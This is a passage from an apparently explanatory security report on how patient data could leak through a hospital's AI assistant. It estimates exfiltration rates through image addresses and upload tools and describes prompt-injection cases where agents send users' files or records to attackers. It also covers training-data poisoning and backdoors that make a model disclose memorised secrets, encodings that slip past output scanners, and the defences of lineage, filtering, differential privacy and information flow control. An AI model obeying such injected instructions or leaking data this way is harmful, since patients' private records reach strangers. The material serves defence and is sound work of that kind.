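If the hospital's search returns 10 records for each question, an answer has room for all 10, and an image address can carry 25, the assistant leaks 10 records per answer. At six answers a minute, that is 60 records a minute, so leaking all 200,000 would take about 56 hours.

Retrieval is the bottleneck. Capping the image address at 12 records would not slow the leak, while capping retrieval at five would double the time to about 111 hours.

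The figure of 25 records assumes that the attacker takes a short extract from each. Common web servers accept addresses of about 8,000 characters by default, which leaves 320 characters per record, enough for a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis. Only about four complete 2 KB records would fit in an address. Address length would then limit the speed of the leak, and the full collection would take nearly six days unless the attacker got several images into each answer.

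The model also has to write every character of data it sends out in an image address. At six answers a minute, it has ten seconds per answer. A fast model could write ten extracts (roughly 800 tokens) in that time, but probably not ten complete records (about 5,000 tokens).

An upload tool avoids this limit because the model only has to name a file, and ordinary software sends the contents. At 10 MB a second, 400 MB would take 40 seconds, 5,000 times faster than the 56-hour leak, even though the upload includes the complete records. Willison (2026) describes a demonstration of such an upload in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files. By default, Cowork could contact only approved sites, but Anthropic's own file-upload service was one of them. The injected instructions supplied the attacker's access key for that service, so the agent uploaded the user's files where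 the attacker could collect them.

The hospital would lose all 200,000 records in 40 seconds only if the agent could open a file containing all of them, such as a backup or a spreadsheet export. If the agent can reach the records only through a search that returns ten at a time, the search limits how fast data can leave, even with a fast upload tool.

#### Who asks the questions

A rate of six answers a minute also requires a person or program to keep asking questions. In EchoLeak, as Reddy and Gujral describe it, data left when the employee asked Copilot a question. Under the hospital's assumptions, a nurse who asks 30 questions a day would leak at most 300 records in that time, and probably far fewer, since many questions would not retrieve the malicious email.

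The faster rate is more realistic for an agent that keeps working without human input, or for an intruder with a stolen login. Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), from the incident response team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, warns that an intruder with stolen credentials can use a company's internal assistant to collect information at machine speed, which requires no injection.

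The 56-hour estimate also assumes that no record comes back twice. If each search returned records at random, the attacker would have only about 63% of them by then. An attacker with a list of patients' names could avoid most of the repetition by asking about each patient in turn.

Knowing how many records could leave in the first few minutes is probably more useful to a privacy officer than knowing how long it would take to extract every record. At 60 records a minute, the details of 900 patients would leak before a response that takes 15 minutes.

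### Getting a secret out of the weights

Whether a reply contains data stored in a model's weights is a matter of chance, so an attacker may have to ask the same question many times. If each reply contains the secret with probability p, the chance that at least one of N replies contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for repeated injection attempts.

Al Mamun and colleagues measured the probabilities below for a fake Social Security number in GPT-2 Small. The query counts are calculated from the formula.

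| Training | p | Queries for a 50% chance | Queries for a 95% chance | Time for 95% at six a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0.003 | 231 | 998 | 2 hours 46 minutes |
| 50 decoys | 0.09 | 8 | 32 | 5 minutes |
| 100 decoys | 0.44 | 2 | 6 | 1 minute |
| Attacker also changes the training objective | 0.92 | 1 | 2 | 20 seconds |

The formula assumes that the service picks each reply at random according to the model's probabilities. Some services always return the most likely reply, so repeating a prompt to them reveals nothing new.

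A program can easily send a thousand queries, particularly if it can send several at once, so the unpoisoned probability of 0.003 is weak protection. That probability is already three million times the chance of guessing a nine-digit number.

#### Recognising the right answer

The attacker also has to work out which reply is correct, and poisoning helps more with this than with speed. At p = 0.44, the true number appears in nearly half the replies, while the wrong numbers are likely to differ from one another. At p = 0.003, the true number appears about three times in a thousand replies, and some wrong numbers may appear just as often.

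An attacker can check a number in other ways. Payment card numbers include a check digit that rules out nine in ten random numbers, but Social Security numbers have no check digit. The attacker might also try the number on a website that asks for it, at some risk of setting off an alarm there.

Al Mamun and colleagues describe a more precise method for an attacker who can see the model's loss, which many commercial services don't reveal. The attacker takes a candidate number, changes a digit or so to produce several neighbours, and computes

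score = (average loss of the neighbours − loss of the candidate) / loss of the candidate

Suppose that after poisoning, the true number has a loss of 0.8 and its neighbours average 20, which gives it a score of 24. A wrong number with a loss of 20, equal to its neighbours' average, scores zero.

This method recovered secrets that asking for the number directly had not, even from models trained with differential privacy at settings that left them usable. Scoring a billion possible numbers would take a very long time, so in practice an attacker would probably start with a shortlist, perhaps of numbers the model had already produced.

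Collecting other people's records in bulk is much slower. In their best result with 50 planted records, Furukawa and Oprea recovered about 445 genuine questions from roughly 40,000 replies. At six replies a minute, that is roughly four genuine questions an hour.

### What the published times measured

Most published figures for the speed of data theft come from security vendors, which draw on their own customers or tests and sell products that promise a faster response. Besides Unit 42, the main sources are CrowdStrike (2026), Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026), and Google's incident response firm Mandiant, whose figures Kutscher (2026) summarises in *M-Trends 2026*. None of the figures below measures how long data takes to leak through a model.

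| Vendor figure | What it measured |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes (Unit 42) | A simulated network attack, from first compromise to theft |
| 72 minutes (Unit 42) | First compromise to theft, for the fastest quarter of real intrusions in 2025 |
| 2 days (Unit 42) | The median for the same intrusions |
| 4 minutes (CrowdStrike) | First access to the start of theft, in one intrusion |
| 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest (CrowdStrike) | First access to movement further into the network |
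| 22 seconds (Kutscher) | The median handover from one criminal group to another |
| 16 minutes at the median, 1 second at the fastest (Zscaler) | Start of a test to an AI system's first critical failure |
| 14 days (Kutscher) | The median time an intruder was present before detection |

The 25-minute figure comes from Palo Alto Networks' blog post *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (14 May 2025), and the 2026 report repeats it. Unit 42 simulated a ransomware attack in which the attacker used AI at every stage, from the initial compromise to the theft of data. The post does not give the amount of data stolen or describe the network's defences.

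Palo Alto Networks calls this a hundredfold increase in speed, apparently compared with the two days that theft typically took in its real cases. The ratio shouldn't carry much weight, because it compares one simulation by specialists with many actual crimes.

*Data Exfiltration In AI Security*, a glossary page from the vendor PurpleSec, has since cited the 25-minute figure to show why a different problem matters, which it defines as the extraction of information "through AI systems."

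The announcement, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), attributes the 72 minutes to "the fastest cases". According to the full report, the quickest quarter of intrusions reached theft within that time, down from 285 minutes the year before. It took less than an hour in 22% of intrusions, while half took two days or more.

Zscaler (2026) tested AI systems and announced that most of them "could be compromised in just 16 minutes". This is the figure most likely to mislead someone assessing an assistant, because it comes from tests of AI systems but does not cover only data leaks. The tests also covered biased answers, off-topic answers and remarks about competitors. Bias tests had the highest failure rate, at 49%, compared with 33% for privacy violations. The report does not include the time it took to extract private data.

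#### Faster attacks on ordinary networks

AI seems to be making ordinary intrusions faster. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which a criminal's AI agents did work that would normally take people about two weeks. The agents finished in under ten hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*. Unit 42 also tested its own agents, called Zealot, on a cloud system, where they stole login credentials and then took data from a database. daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack* reports that this took two to three minutes from first access to theft.

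These cases matter to the hospital because the same 200,000 records are presumably also in a conventional database. An intruder who reaches that database does not need to extract them ten at a time through the assistant.

#### Times for prompt injection

Very few leaks by prompt injection have been timed. The clearest measurements are one to eight minutes for ReLeak's generated files and a few seconds in the Cloud Security Alliance demonstration, and neither includes the amount of data leaked. Reddy and Gujral report no timing for EchoLeak, but its image loads with the answer, which suggests the leak takes seconds.

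CrowdStrike says that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations, to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. This is a vendor's count of real attacks, but CrowdStrike doesn't say how long they took or how much data was stolen. Some of these attackers may already have had access to the victim's computers, which is a different problem from a stranger sending an email. Kutscher describes a program that works from inside in this way, QUIETVAULT, which looks for AI tools on an infected machine and gives them ready-made prompts to search for configuration files.

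#### How long detection takes

Mandiant's median of 14 days was up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean workers hired under false identities. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of investigations.

Unit 42's median time to theft was two days, so the 14-day figure suggests that the data has often been gone for more than a week before anyone notices. This is only a rough estimate because the two firms investigated different incidents.

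No comparable figure exists for leaks through AI systems. The delay could well be longer, because the usual signs of an intrusion, such as malware or a strange login, may be missing. Kutscher warns that some victims who kept logs for the usual 90 days could not see how an intruder got in, because one kind of malware had stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. The hospital would have the same trouble tracing a training record planted six months before the model first leaked anything.

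### Which claims of speed hold

"Seconds" is accurate for a handful of records, counted from when a planted instruction takes effect. In the hospital's case, that means up to ten short extracts from one answer. "Seconds" would also be accurate for the whole 400 MB if an agent could open a complete export and upload it. However, the 40-second figure is a calculation, and no one has published a timed theft of that kind.

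ReLeak's generated files or one strongly memorised number could leak within minutes. Several hundred extracts from the retrieval store could also leak within minutes if something keeps asking new questions. Extracting the whole store that way would take days.

Neither word fits poisoned training if the time is counted from when the files are planted, because the hospital must first train and release the model. Unit 42's 25-minute figure belongs in the hospital's plans for a network break-in, where it is a reasonable guide to how little time there may be to respond.

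The slow leak may also be harder to spot. Sixty extracts a minute come to about 19 KB, less than a single picture on many web pages, and would not trigger an alarm set to catch a 400 MB upload.

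## Controlling what enters training and retrieval

An attacker can't extract a record that the system never held, however slow and quiet the attack. The hospital's first decision is therefore what to let in, and these steps work best in this order:

1. Keep regulated data out where the task doesn't need it.
2. Record where everything else came from.
3. Verify that it hasn't changed since it arrived.
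4. Screen it for planted records.
5. Limit what the model can memorise.
6. Keep the means to undo a mistake.

Screening has the most discouraging test results of the six, so the hospital shouldn't count on it to make up for skipping the others.

### Keeping out what the task does not need

The hospital fine-tuned its model on 5,000 message threads to make it write like the staff. A good reply rarely depends on the patient's real name or date of birth, so the hospital could have removed those before training. It could also have left out the most sensitive threads, such as those about HIV or psychiatric care.

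Software can find card numbers and other data in fixed formats by their pattern, and a language model can pick out names and addresses in ordinary sentences. Unlike most organisations, the hospital already knows who each patient is, so it can take the patient's name, telephone number and date of birth from the chart and search the thread for those exact details. That search will miss other people the patient names, such as a sister.

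*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners abroad, recommends replacing identifiers with false but realistic values. This seems better than leaving blanks, because the software will miss some real identifiers, and someone who extracts a thread can't tell them from the false ones. If the 5,000 threads contain 15,000 identifiers and the software finds 99% of them, 150 real ones still go into training.

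A thread can also identify a patient without naming anyone, through an unusual job or injury. The US health rules (45 CFR 164.514) allow two ways to de-identify data. The hospital can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know that the rest could identify someone, or an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. It's hard to be sure of either with free text. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, issued in March 2026 by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from several other countries, warns that such measures don't prevent extraction, though they can reduce the damage.

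Masking is of little use in the retrieval store because a nurse needs the real record. The hospital can instead limit which records it indexes. If the assistant serves only current patients and there are 30,000 of them, the other 170,000 records can stay in the ordinary database.

The NSA advises organisations to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. By the same reasoning, a model trained on health records needs as much protection as the records.

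### What a usable lineage record contains

Data lineage is the record of where a piece of data came from, who changed it, and which datasets and models it went into. For one of the hospital's message threads, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Thread T-20931 |
| Source | Patient portal |
| Contributors | Patient account P-4471, opened online without an identity check; nurse N-118 |
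| Time | Received 3 March 2026, 09:14; added to training data 2 April 2026 |
| Hash of the original | 9f2c… |
| Transformations | Removed quoted text; replaced four identifiers; tool version 2.3, run by engineer E-07 |
| Hash of the result | 41ab… |
| Legal basis | Privacy office approval 26-014, for training the staff assistant only |
| Datasets | threads-2026-04 |
| Models | assistant-3, assistant-4 |

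The entry needs two hashes because editing even one character changes the hash. With only the original hash, nobody could match the thread in the training file to the one the patient sent. The contributor field should also record how the hospital confirmed the contributor's identity, since anyone can open an online account under a false name.

The legal basis belongs there because permission to hold a message doesn't automatically cover every use of it. If an engineer later wants to use the thread for a chat service open to patients, approval 26-014 doesn't cover that use.

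The NSA recommends keeping lineage in a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones undetected. This can conflict with a patient's right to have data erased, and the NSA accepts that organisations may have to delete old material. A sensible compromise is to store the message text elsewhere and put only hashes and reference numbers in the ledger. The ledger still needs protection because it links accounts to health messages. An ordinary hash of a short value, such as a nine-digit number, also hides very little, because a computer can hash every possible number within minutes and look for the match. Hashing the whole thread or using a secret key prevents this kind of guessing.

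### Finding every model a bad contributor touched

Suppose the hospital learns in October that nobody real stands behind account P-4471. A useful lineage system lets it work forwards from the account:

1. Search for the contributor. The account wrote 60 threads.
2. Search for the datasets that contain those threads. Fifty-two went into threads-2026-04, and all 60 are in the retrieval store.
3. Search for the models trained on that dataset, which are assistant-3 and assistant-4.
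4. Search for models derived from those two. The hospital trained a small intake chatbot on replies that assistant-3 had written.

The intake chatbot was not trained directly on any of the account's threads, but it learned from a model that was. Searching only the training files would miss the chatbot, so each model's entry has to name the models it came from.

The hospital can withdraw the 60 threads from the retrieval store that afternoon. It is less clear whether the models are dangerous, because a false patient writes only one side of each thread. The hospital would still be wise to retrain them, since retraining on 5,000 threads is a fairly small job.

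The hospital must rely on the supplier for the lineage of the model it bought. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what a "software bill of materials" (an ingredients list) for AI should contain. The entry for each model should include a hash of the weights, the producers (which can include the companies that pretrained or fine-tuned it) and any earlier model it came from. Whoever compiles the bill of materials should sign it. A section on datasets covers their identity and provenance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The G7's list is voluntary, but buyers can use it to question suppliers and find out which ones can't name the model theirs came from.

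### Signed manifests and what a signature proves

A manifest lists every file or record in a dataset with its hash. Whoever approves the dataset signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key. Before training, software uses the matching public key to check the signature, then recalculates each hash and compares it with the list. The NSA advises stopping the run and auditing the whole database if anything differs. It also recommends that anyone who later changes the dataset sign each change.

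Checking hashes works very well against tampering after approval. It also protects datasets that are only lists of web addresses, provided the publisher supplied a hash of each item, because the downloader can discard anything that no longer matches. The NSA reports that buying enough lapsed domains to poison such a dataset can cost about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one image collection.

A valid signature proves whose key signed a record, but not that the record is harmless. NCSC-NZ points out that this kind of verification compares data with the source, so it can't reveal changes made before publication. A labelling contractor with an approved account can write 50 poisoned threads, and every one will carry a valid signature. The hospital's own portal would sign patients' messages, and its signature would show only which account sent the text.

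Lineage also lets the hospital cap the number of threads it accepts from each patient account. Leaking other people's data took roughly 50 to 100 planted records in the published experiments, so with a cap of ten threads, an attacker would need at least five accounts, each with a plausible history. This is an inference from those counts, and no experiment has established how well such a cap works. The cap doesn't protect against a contractor who legitimately writes thousands of records, so somebody outside the contractor's firm needs to check a sample of that work.

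### Source labels on retrieved documents

A model receives a retrieved passage as text, and nothing in that text reliably shows who wrote it. Anyone can send an email that begins "from the hospital pharmacy". The software that receives a document can identify the channel it came through, so it should record that channel in a label on arrival and store the label outside the text, where the document's author can't write.

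For the hospital, one label for each patient's record would be almost useless. Most of the 200,000 records probably include something from a patient or an outside clinic, so nearly all would carry the label "outside". Labels on individual passages keep the distinction:

| Passage in one patient's record | Writer | Origin | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant's note | Member of staff | Inside | Care team |
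| Free-text answer on intake form | Patient | Outside | Care team |
| Referral letter | Outside clinic | Outside | Care team |
| Summary of all three | Assistant | Outside | Care team |

When an assistant summarizes outside text, such as a referral letter, an instruction in that text could carry over into the summary. Anything derived from several passages should therefore take the least trusted origin among them and the strictest rule on who can read it. The same applies to notes the assistant saves to memory. A passage without a label should count as outside text.

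A complete label also includes the document's hash, contributor and arrival time, so the search for account P-4471 can find its passages as well as its threads. Labels block nothing unless access rules use them, such as a rule that the assistant may not send mail while outside text is in its context window. The NSA warns that an attacker who can modify metadata puts the system at risk, so very few people should be allowed to change labels.

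### How well filters find poisoned records

Furukawa and Oprea tested four types of filter on a mixture of 100 planted records and 5,040 genuine ones. Three (CVDD, DATE and SIK) are anomaly detectors, which look for text unlike the rest. The fourth was a language model that checked each record against written criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy. The researchers ran each anomaly detector three times, on the requests, on the replies and on both together, so there were ten tests including the one of the language model.

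They reported three measures:

precision = planted records flagged / all records flagged

recall = planted records flagged / all planted records

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a filter has low precision, staff waste time on false alarms, and if it has low recall, poisoned data gets through. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, and a perfect filter scores 1.

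| Filter and what it read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD, replies | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| CVDD, requests and replies | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.139 |
| DATE, requests | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| Language model, requests and replies | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| SIK, replies | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| The other five tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper says that most configurations detected nothing, but its table shows this for exactly half. The others did little better. A filter that flagged 2% of the records at random would score about 0.02 on every measure, so SIK and the language model did no better than chance. DATE's recall of 0.400 makes it look more effective than it was. The researchers merged identical texts before running the detectors, and the attack used only five different requests, so DATE apparently found two of the five while flagging about 100 requests in all.

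CVDD's best score corresponds to roughly 38 planted records caught and 65 false alarms. The hospital could review the 103 flagged threads by hand in a day or two. But about 60 planted records would remain, and on one model 50 had worked as well as 100, so filtering out more than a third of the poison could leave the attack about as strong as before.

The detectors also had an advantage in this test. They were set to flag 2% of the data because that was the true share of poison, which a real defender wouldn't know. But the results come from one attack on one set of mathematics questions, and the planted records were ordinary, sensible questions of the same kind, which made them about as hard to detect as poison can be. A filter designed for a hospital's own messages might do better.

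Simple checks based on how the known attacks work may be more useful than a general search for oddities. Each of the five requests in this attack appeared about 20 times, so counting repeats before merging them would have exposed the repetition immediately, though an attacker could vary the wording. The decoy attack of Al Mamun and colleagues puts many different Social Security numbers where one person's number belongs. Comparing every number with the hospital's patient register is an even better check for this attack, and the hospital should reject any record that doesn't match.

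### Deduplication and loss on replies only

A model is more likely to memorise text that it sees repeatedly, so removing duplicates protects the people in them. Exact copies have the same hash and are easy to find. For near copies, software can break each text into short overlapping runs of words and calculate

similarity = runs that both texts contain / runs that either text contains

A pair counts as a duplicate if it scores above a chosen threshold, perhaps 0.8. The NSA recommends deduplication mainly because duplicates make models less accurate, and it gives no figure for how much deduplication reduces leakage.

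The hospital's worst duplicates are probably inside single threads. Many mail programs quote the whole earlier conversation under each reply. If a patient's first message appears once and then in five quotations, three training passes expose the model to it 18 times instead of three. Comparing whole threads wouldn't reveal these repeats, so the software has to strip quoted text first.

The next measure is to train the model on the staff's words only. Training normally adds up the loss on every token in the thread. With response-only loss, the software multiplies each token's loss by a mask:

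loss = −Σ mₜ log P(token t | earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 1 for tokens in a staff reply and 0 for tokens in a patient's message. The model still reads the patient's message as context, but training no longer rewards it for predicting that message.

Furukawa and Oprea's full results support this measure, with a qualification. The table gives the percentage of other people's questions that the researchers recovered after planting 100 records.

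| Model and dataset | Near-verbatim, loss on all text | Near-verbatim, replies only | Same meaning, loss on all text | Same meaning, replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 6.48 | 1.70 | 7.25 | 2.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 2.77 | 1.07 | 5.26 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 1.28 | 0.38 | 4.33 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 6.07 | 0.77 | 10.1 | 2.89 |

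Near-verbatim recovery fell by 61% to 87%. Recovery of the meaning, with different wording or numbers, fell by somewhat less, and poisoning still raised it in all four cases. At a recovery rate of 2.89%, an attacker could get the substance of about 145 of the hospital's 5,000 threads. Even a paraphrase of a patient's story may be enough for a neighbour to recognise the patient.

Response-only loss is still the best value of the measures in this section, since it costs the hospital almost nothing. It doesn't protect the staff's replies, so removing identifiers matters most there.

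### Differentially private training

The limit that differential privacy puts on any one record's influence has an exact definition. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) measures how much the two cases may differ, and a smaller value means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for the limit failing. If both are 0, the record's contents don't affect the probability of getting any particular model, so the model reveals nothing about that record.

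In the usual method, the software calculates how each record would change the weights at each training step, scales down any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise to the total. More noise lowers ε, and more training steps raise it.

Epsilon is easier to judge with a particular secret in mind. A random guess at a nine-digit number has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, and, ignoring δ, access to the model can multiply that chance by at most e^ε. This factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10, where the chance could reach one in 45,000. Above about ε = 20.7, the factor exceeds a billion and the guarantee no longer limits the chance of guessing the number, though noise may still help in practice.

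This limit holds whatever else is in the training data, including poisoned records. But it applies to a single record, so a patient with six threads in the file is protected only at 6ε. The hospital would do better to combine each patient's threads into one record before training.

Adding noise during training can severely reduce accuracy. Al Mamun and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small at six noise levels. Lower validation loss means a better model. The last column is calculated from the formula above.

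| Noise | ε | Validation loss | Guaranteed limit on guessing a nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.77 | About 1 in 45,000 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 3.98 | None |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.71 | None |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.33 | None |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.88 | None |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.68 | None |

If these are average losses per token, the model with almost no noise typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 51%, and the model at ε = 10 gave it less than 1%. The only setting with a meaningful guarantee for a Social Security number therefore produced a model too inaccurate to be useful. These results come from one small model, and a larger model or a more experienced team may lose much less accuracy. A hospital that wants to try differential privacy should measure how much accuracy it loses on its own task.

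In Al Mamun and colleagues' table, the true number ranked first only at the two lowest noise levels, where ε was infinite and there was no privacy guarantee to break. At ε = 10, it scored below the average of the alternatives. They present the signal that remained in the model's loss after private training as a way around differential privacy, but these results support a narrower claim.

A supplier's claim of "differentially private training" means little unless the supplier also gives ε and δ and says whether they apply to a record or to a person. The hospital should stop the service from returning token probabilities, because a user can calculate the loss from them. Chat users don't need these probabilities, and engineers who need them for testing can get them through a separate interface with its own access list. Even with the probabilities hidden, an attacker can still ask the same question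 many times and count the answers.

### Keeping the means to undo

The hospital will eventually find that it let in data it should have kept out. To remove a thread completely from a fine-tuned model, it needs to have kept the original base model, the training file, the settings and the lineage records, so that it can train again without the thread. It also needs an earlier working model to run in the meantime, and the lineage records show which saved versions predate the bad data.

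Training the existing model further on clean data is a poor substitute. When Souly and colleagues did this for at least 1,700 more steps, their backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed into the earlier training. The hospital wouldn't know how the data had been mixed, so it couldn't tell when to stop.

Fully removing a document from the retrieval store means deleting the document, its passages and their embeddings, along with any summary or saved memory the assistant made from it. These can be found through their inherited labels.

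Old training files and models contain regulated data too, so keeping them forever creates a different risk. A reasonable rule is to keep them under the same access controls as patient records while any model descended from them is in use, and then for a fixed period in case poisoning is discovered late. A poisoned file can sit in storage for six months before a training run uses it, so a 90-day limit would be too short.

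### What official guidance and EU law ask for

The NSA document covers most of these steps, including provenance records, signatures, masking, deduplication and differential privacy. It acknowledges that filtering is "a best-effort endeavor". It recommends these measures without testing how well they work, so an auditor can use it as a checklist but not as evidence that a control is effective.

It suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided they are few. But in later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Furukawa and Oprea, extra clean data made little difference.

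The March 2026 guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners is the closest thing to a successor. The NSA signed it, though CISA isn't among the listed agencies. It adds a quarantine for outside data and recommends that organisations require a bill of materials for AI. It also states that attackers are already poisoning training data, citing the NSA document, but that document describes how cheap and feasible such attacks would be and doesn't identify any victims.

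The European Union's AI Act will require some of this for "high-risk" systems. Article 10 requires their providers to manage training data properly, which includes documenting its origin and, for personal data, why it was first collected. Article 15 requires appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and attacks on confidentiality. Neither article prescribes a particular filter or a value of ε.

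The European Union postponed both articles in an amending regulation dated 24 July 2026 in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

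An assistant that summarises mail and drafts replies would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first would. A European hospital has little reason to wait in either case, because the GDPR already requires security appropriate to the risk, and the amended Act confirms that data protection law applies to personal data in AI systems.

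## Controlling what the system may read and where it may send

The assistant needs access to some regulated data, because a nurse can't answer a patient without the record. The hospital can control which records the assistant fetches for each user and where its output can go. Access checks keep staff from seeing records they shouldn't. They do much less against a crafted prompt in a stranger's email, because the assistant is acting with the access of an employee who is allowed to see the data, so the hospital also needs to restrict where the output can be sent.

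### Checking the asker's rights before the search

Retrieval that respects permissions works in four steps:

1. When the software indexes a passage, it stores a list of the people or groups who may read it.
2. When somebody asks a question, the software takes their identity from the hospital's login system, never from the text of the question.
3. It discards every passage that this person may not read.
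4. It ranks the remaining passages and gives the best matches to the model.

The order matters. If the software ranked first and discarded afterwards, a receptionist's search could match ten restricted passages and return nothing useful.

The stored lists can go out of date. A nurse who changes wards can keep searching the old ward's records until the software updates its index. Checking permissions in the live record system for each question avoids this but slows answers. The assistant also inherits any excessive access rights that staff already have. An employee who could open any of the 200,000 records, but only one at a time, can now search all of them with one question.

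A supplier that serves several hospitals should give each one its own data store and credentials, which is called tenant separation. In a shared store, one forgotten filter can expose one hospital's patient records to another. Data should also be separated by purpose within a hospital, since a billing assistant does not need psychiatric notes.

The assistant's credentials should work for only one user and one data store, and should expire within minutes so that an intruder who finds one in a log the next day can't use it. A valid credential lets the assistant connect, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that it doesn't establish which specific actions are authorised, so the software must also check each action.

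Read-only access is a sensible default because it keeps the assistant from changing records or sending mail. But an assistant that can read web pages can still leak data, because the address of a page it requests can contain that data. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI agents with permission only to read the web wrote to a public wiki.

### Why valid permissions don't stop an injection

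When a stranger's email makes a nurse's AI assistant search for a patient, the software checks the nurse's rights and correctly allows the search. In Reddy and Gujral's account of EchoLeak, Copilot also read only what the victim could already read.

Microsoft's developer article *Information-flow control* offers a good rule of thumb: anything an agent can do for a user, it can also do because of an attacker's injection or a mistake by the model.

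Permission checks still limit the damage. If the nurse may read the records of 400 patients on one ward, the stranger can get at most those 400, one five-hundredth of the full store. Narrowing staff permissions is therefore worthwhile even though it doesn't prevent the attack.

### Why a fine-tuned model can't check permissions

A retrieval store keeps each record separate, so software can withhold one and return another. Fine-tuning mixes all 5,000 message threads into the same weights, which the model uses for every user, so software can't lock individual threads. The prompt can include an instruction not to reveal certain threads, but the model may not follow it.

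The safe rule is to let people query a model only if they have the right to read everything it was trained on. If two groups of staff have different rights, the hospital can train a separate model for each or train a shared one only on threads that both may read. Threads from the psychiatric ward, for example, would go into a model that only the ward uses, or into no model at all. A chat service for patients should use a model that was not trained on other patients' threads.

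### Four exit controls and how they fail

An allow-list names the sites that the assistant or the user's browser may contact, and blocks all others. It stops requests sent straight to an attacker's server, but fails when an approved site forwards data, as Teams did in EchoLeak and Bing did in SearchLeak, or when the attacker has an account on an approved site. Before adding a site, the hospital should ask whether a stranger could read what the assistant sends there. Kim and colleagues point out that a fixed list is either insecure or too restrictive, because fetching a public page is normally harmless, but not if the address contains confidential data.

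Turning off external images blocks a route that researchers have repeatedly used to extract data, and staff lose little apart from logos. Data can still leave by other routes, such as the page-opening tool that PromptArmor used against Rovo. A safer tool would open only addresses that the user typed or a search returned. An attacker could still plant several addresses and infer something from which one the assistant opened, but this would leak a little information at a time instead of whole records.

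Human approval means that a person must confirm each message before the system sends it. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are presumably legitimate. But approval works better when requests are rare, so the hospital might require it only for mail to outside addresses. The approval screen should show the real recipient and the full text, because an attacker could control a summary written by the model.

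Output scanning searches outgoing text for regulated data, and is better at catching accidental leaks than deliberate theft. It works well on card numbers and patient numbers, which have fixed formats, and a hospital can also check for names on its patient register. But in CoSnitch, the injected prompt could make Copilot encode the data before sending it. Even a scanner that decodes common encodings would probably miss a diagnosis the model had paraphrased.

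### Information flow control, step by step

These controls judge a message by its destination or its appearance. Information flow control also takes account of where the data came from. Microsoft describes three steps:

1. Label the data. Everything the assistant reads gets two labels, one listing who may read it and one recording whether it came from a trusted source.
2. Carry the labels along. Text that the model writes after reading A and B gets the stricter combination of their labels:

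   readers of the result = readers of A ∩ readers of B

The result counts as trusted only if both A and B are trusted.
3. Before each tool call, a program outside the model compares the labels with a rule, then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

In the example of the stranger's email, the email is untrusted, and its permitted readers are the stranger and the nurse. Only the care team may read the patient's record. Once both are in the context window, anything the model writes is untrusted, and only the nurse may read it, because only the nurse is on both lists. When the model tries to email the record to the stranger, the program blocks the message, even though the email completely fooled the model, because the stranger isn't a permitted reader.

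An image request is treated the same way if the hospital classes outside websites as public. But if it classes Bing as a trusted reader, the data leaves as it did in SearchLeak. Even with labels, the hospital still has to find out who can receive data through each service.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two rules. The first allows an important action only if trusted text alone led to it, and the second allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. A system can require both or accept either. If either is enough, a nurse can deliberately send a record to an outside clinic, provided no untrusted text is in the context. However, designers of these systems assume that the model itself is trustworthy. A model with a backdoor could send private data without having read anything untrusted, and a system that accepts either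 rule would allow it.

In the simplest version of this method, once the assistant reads one outside email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the program blocks most of it. This is a serious drawback in practice because a hospital assistant reads outside email all day.

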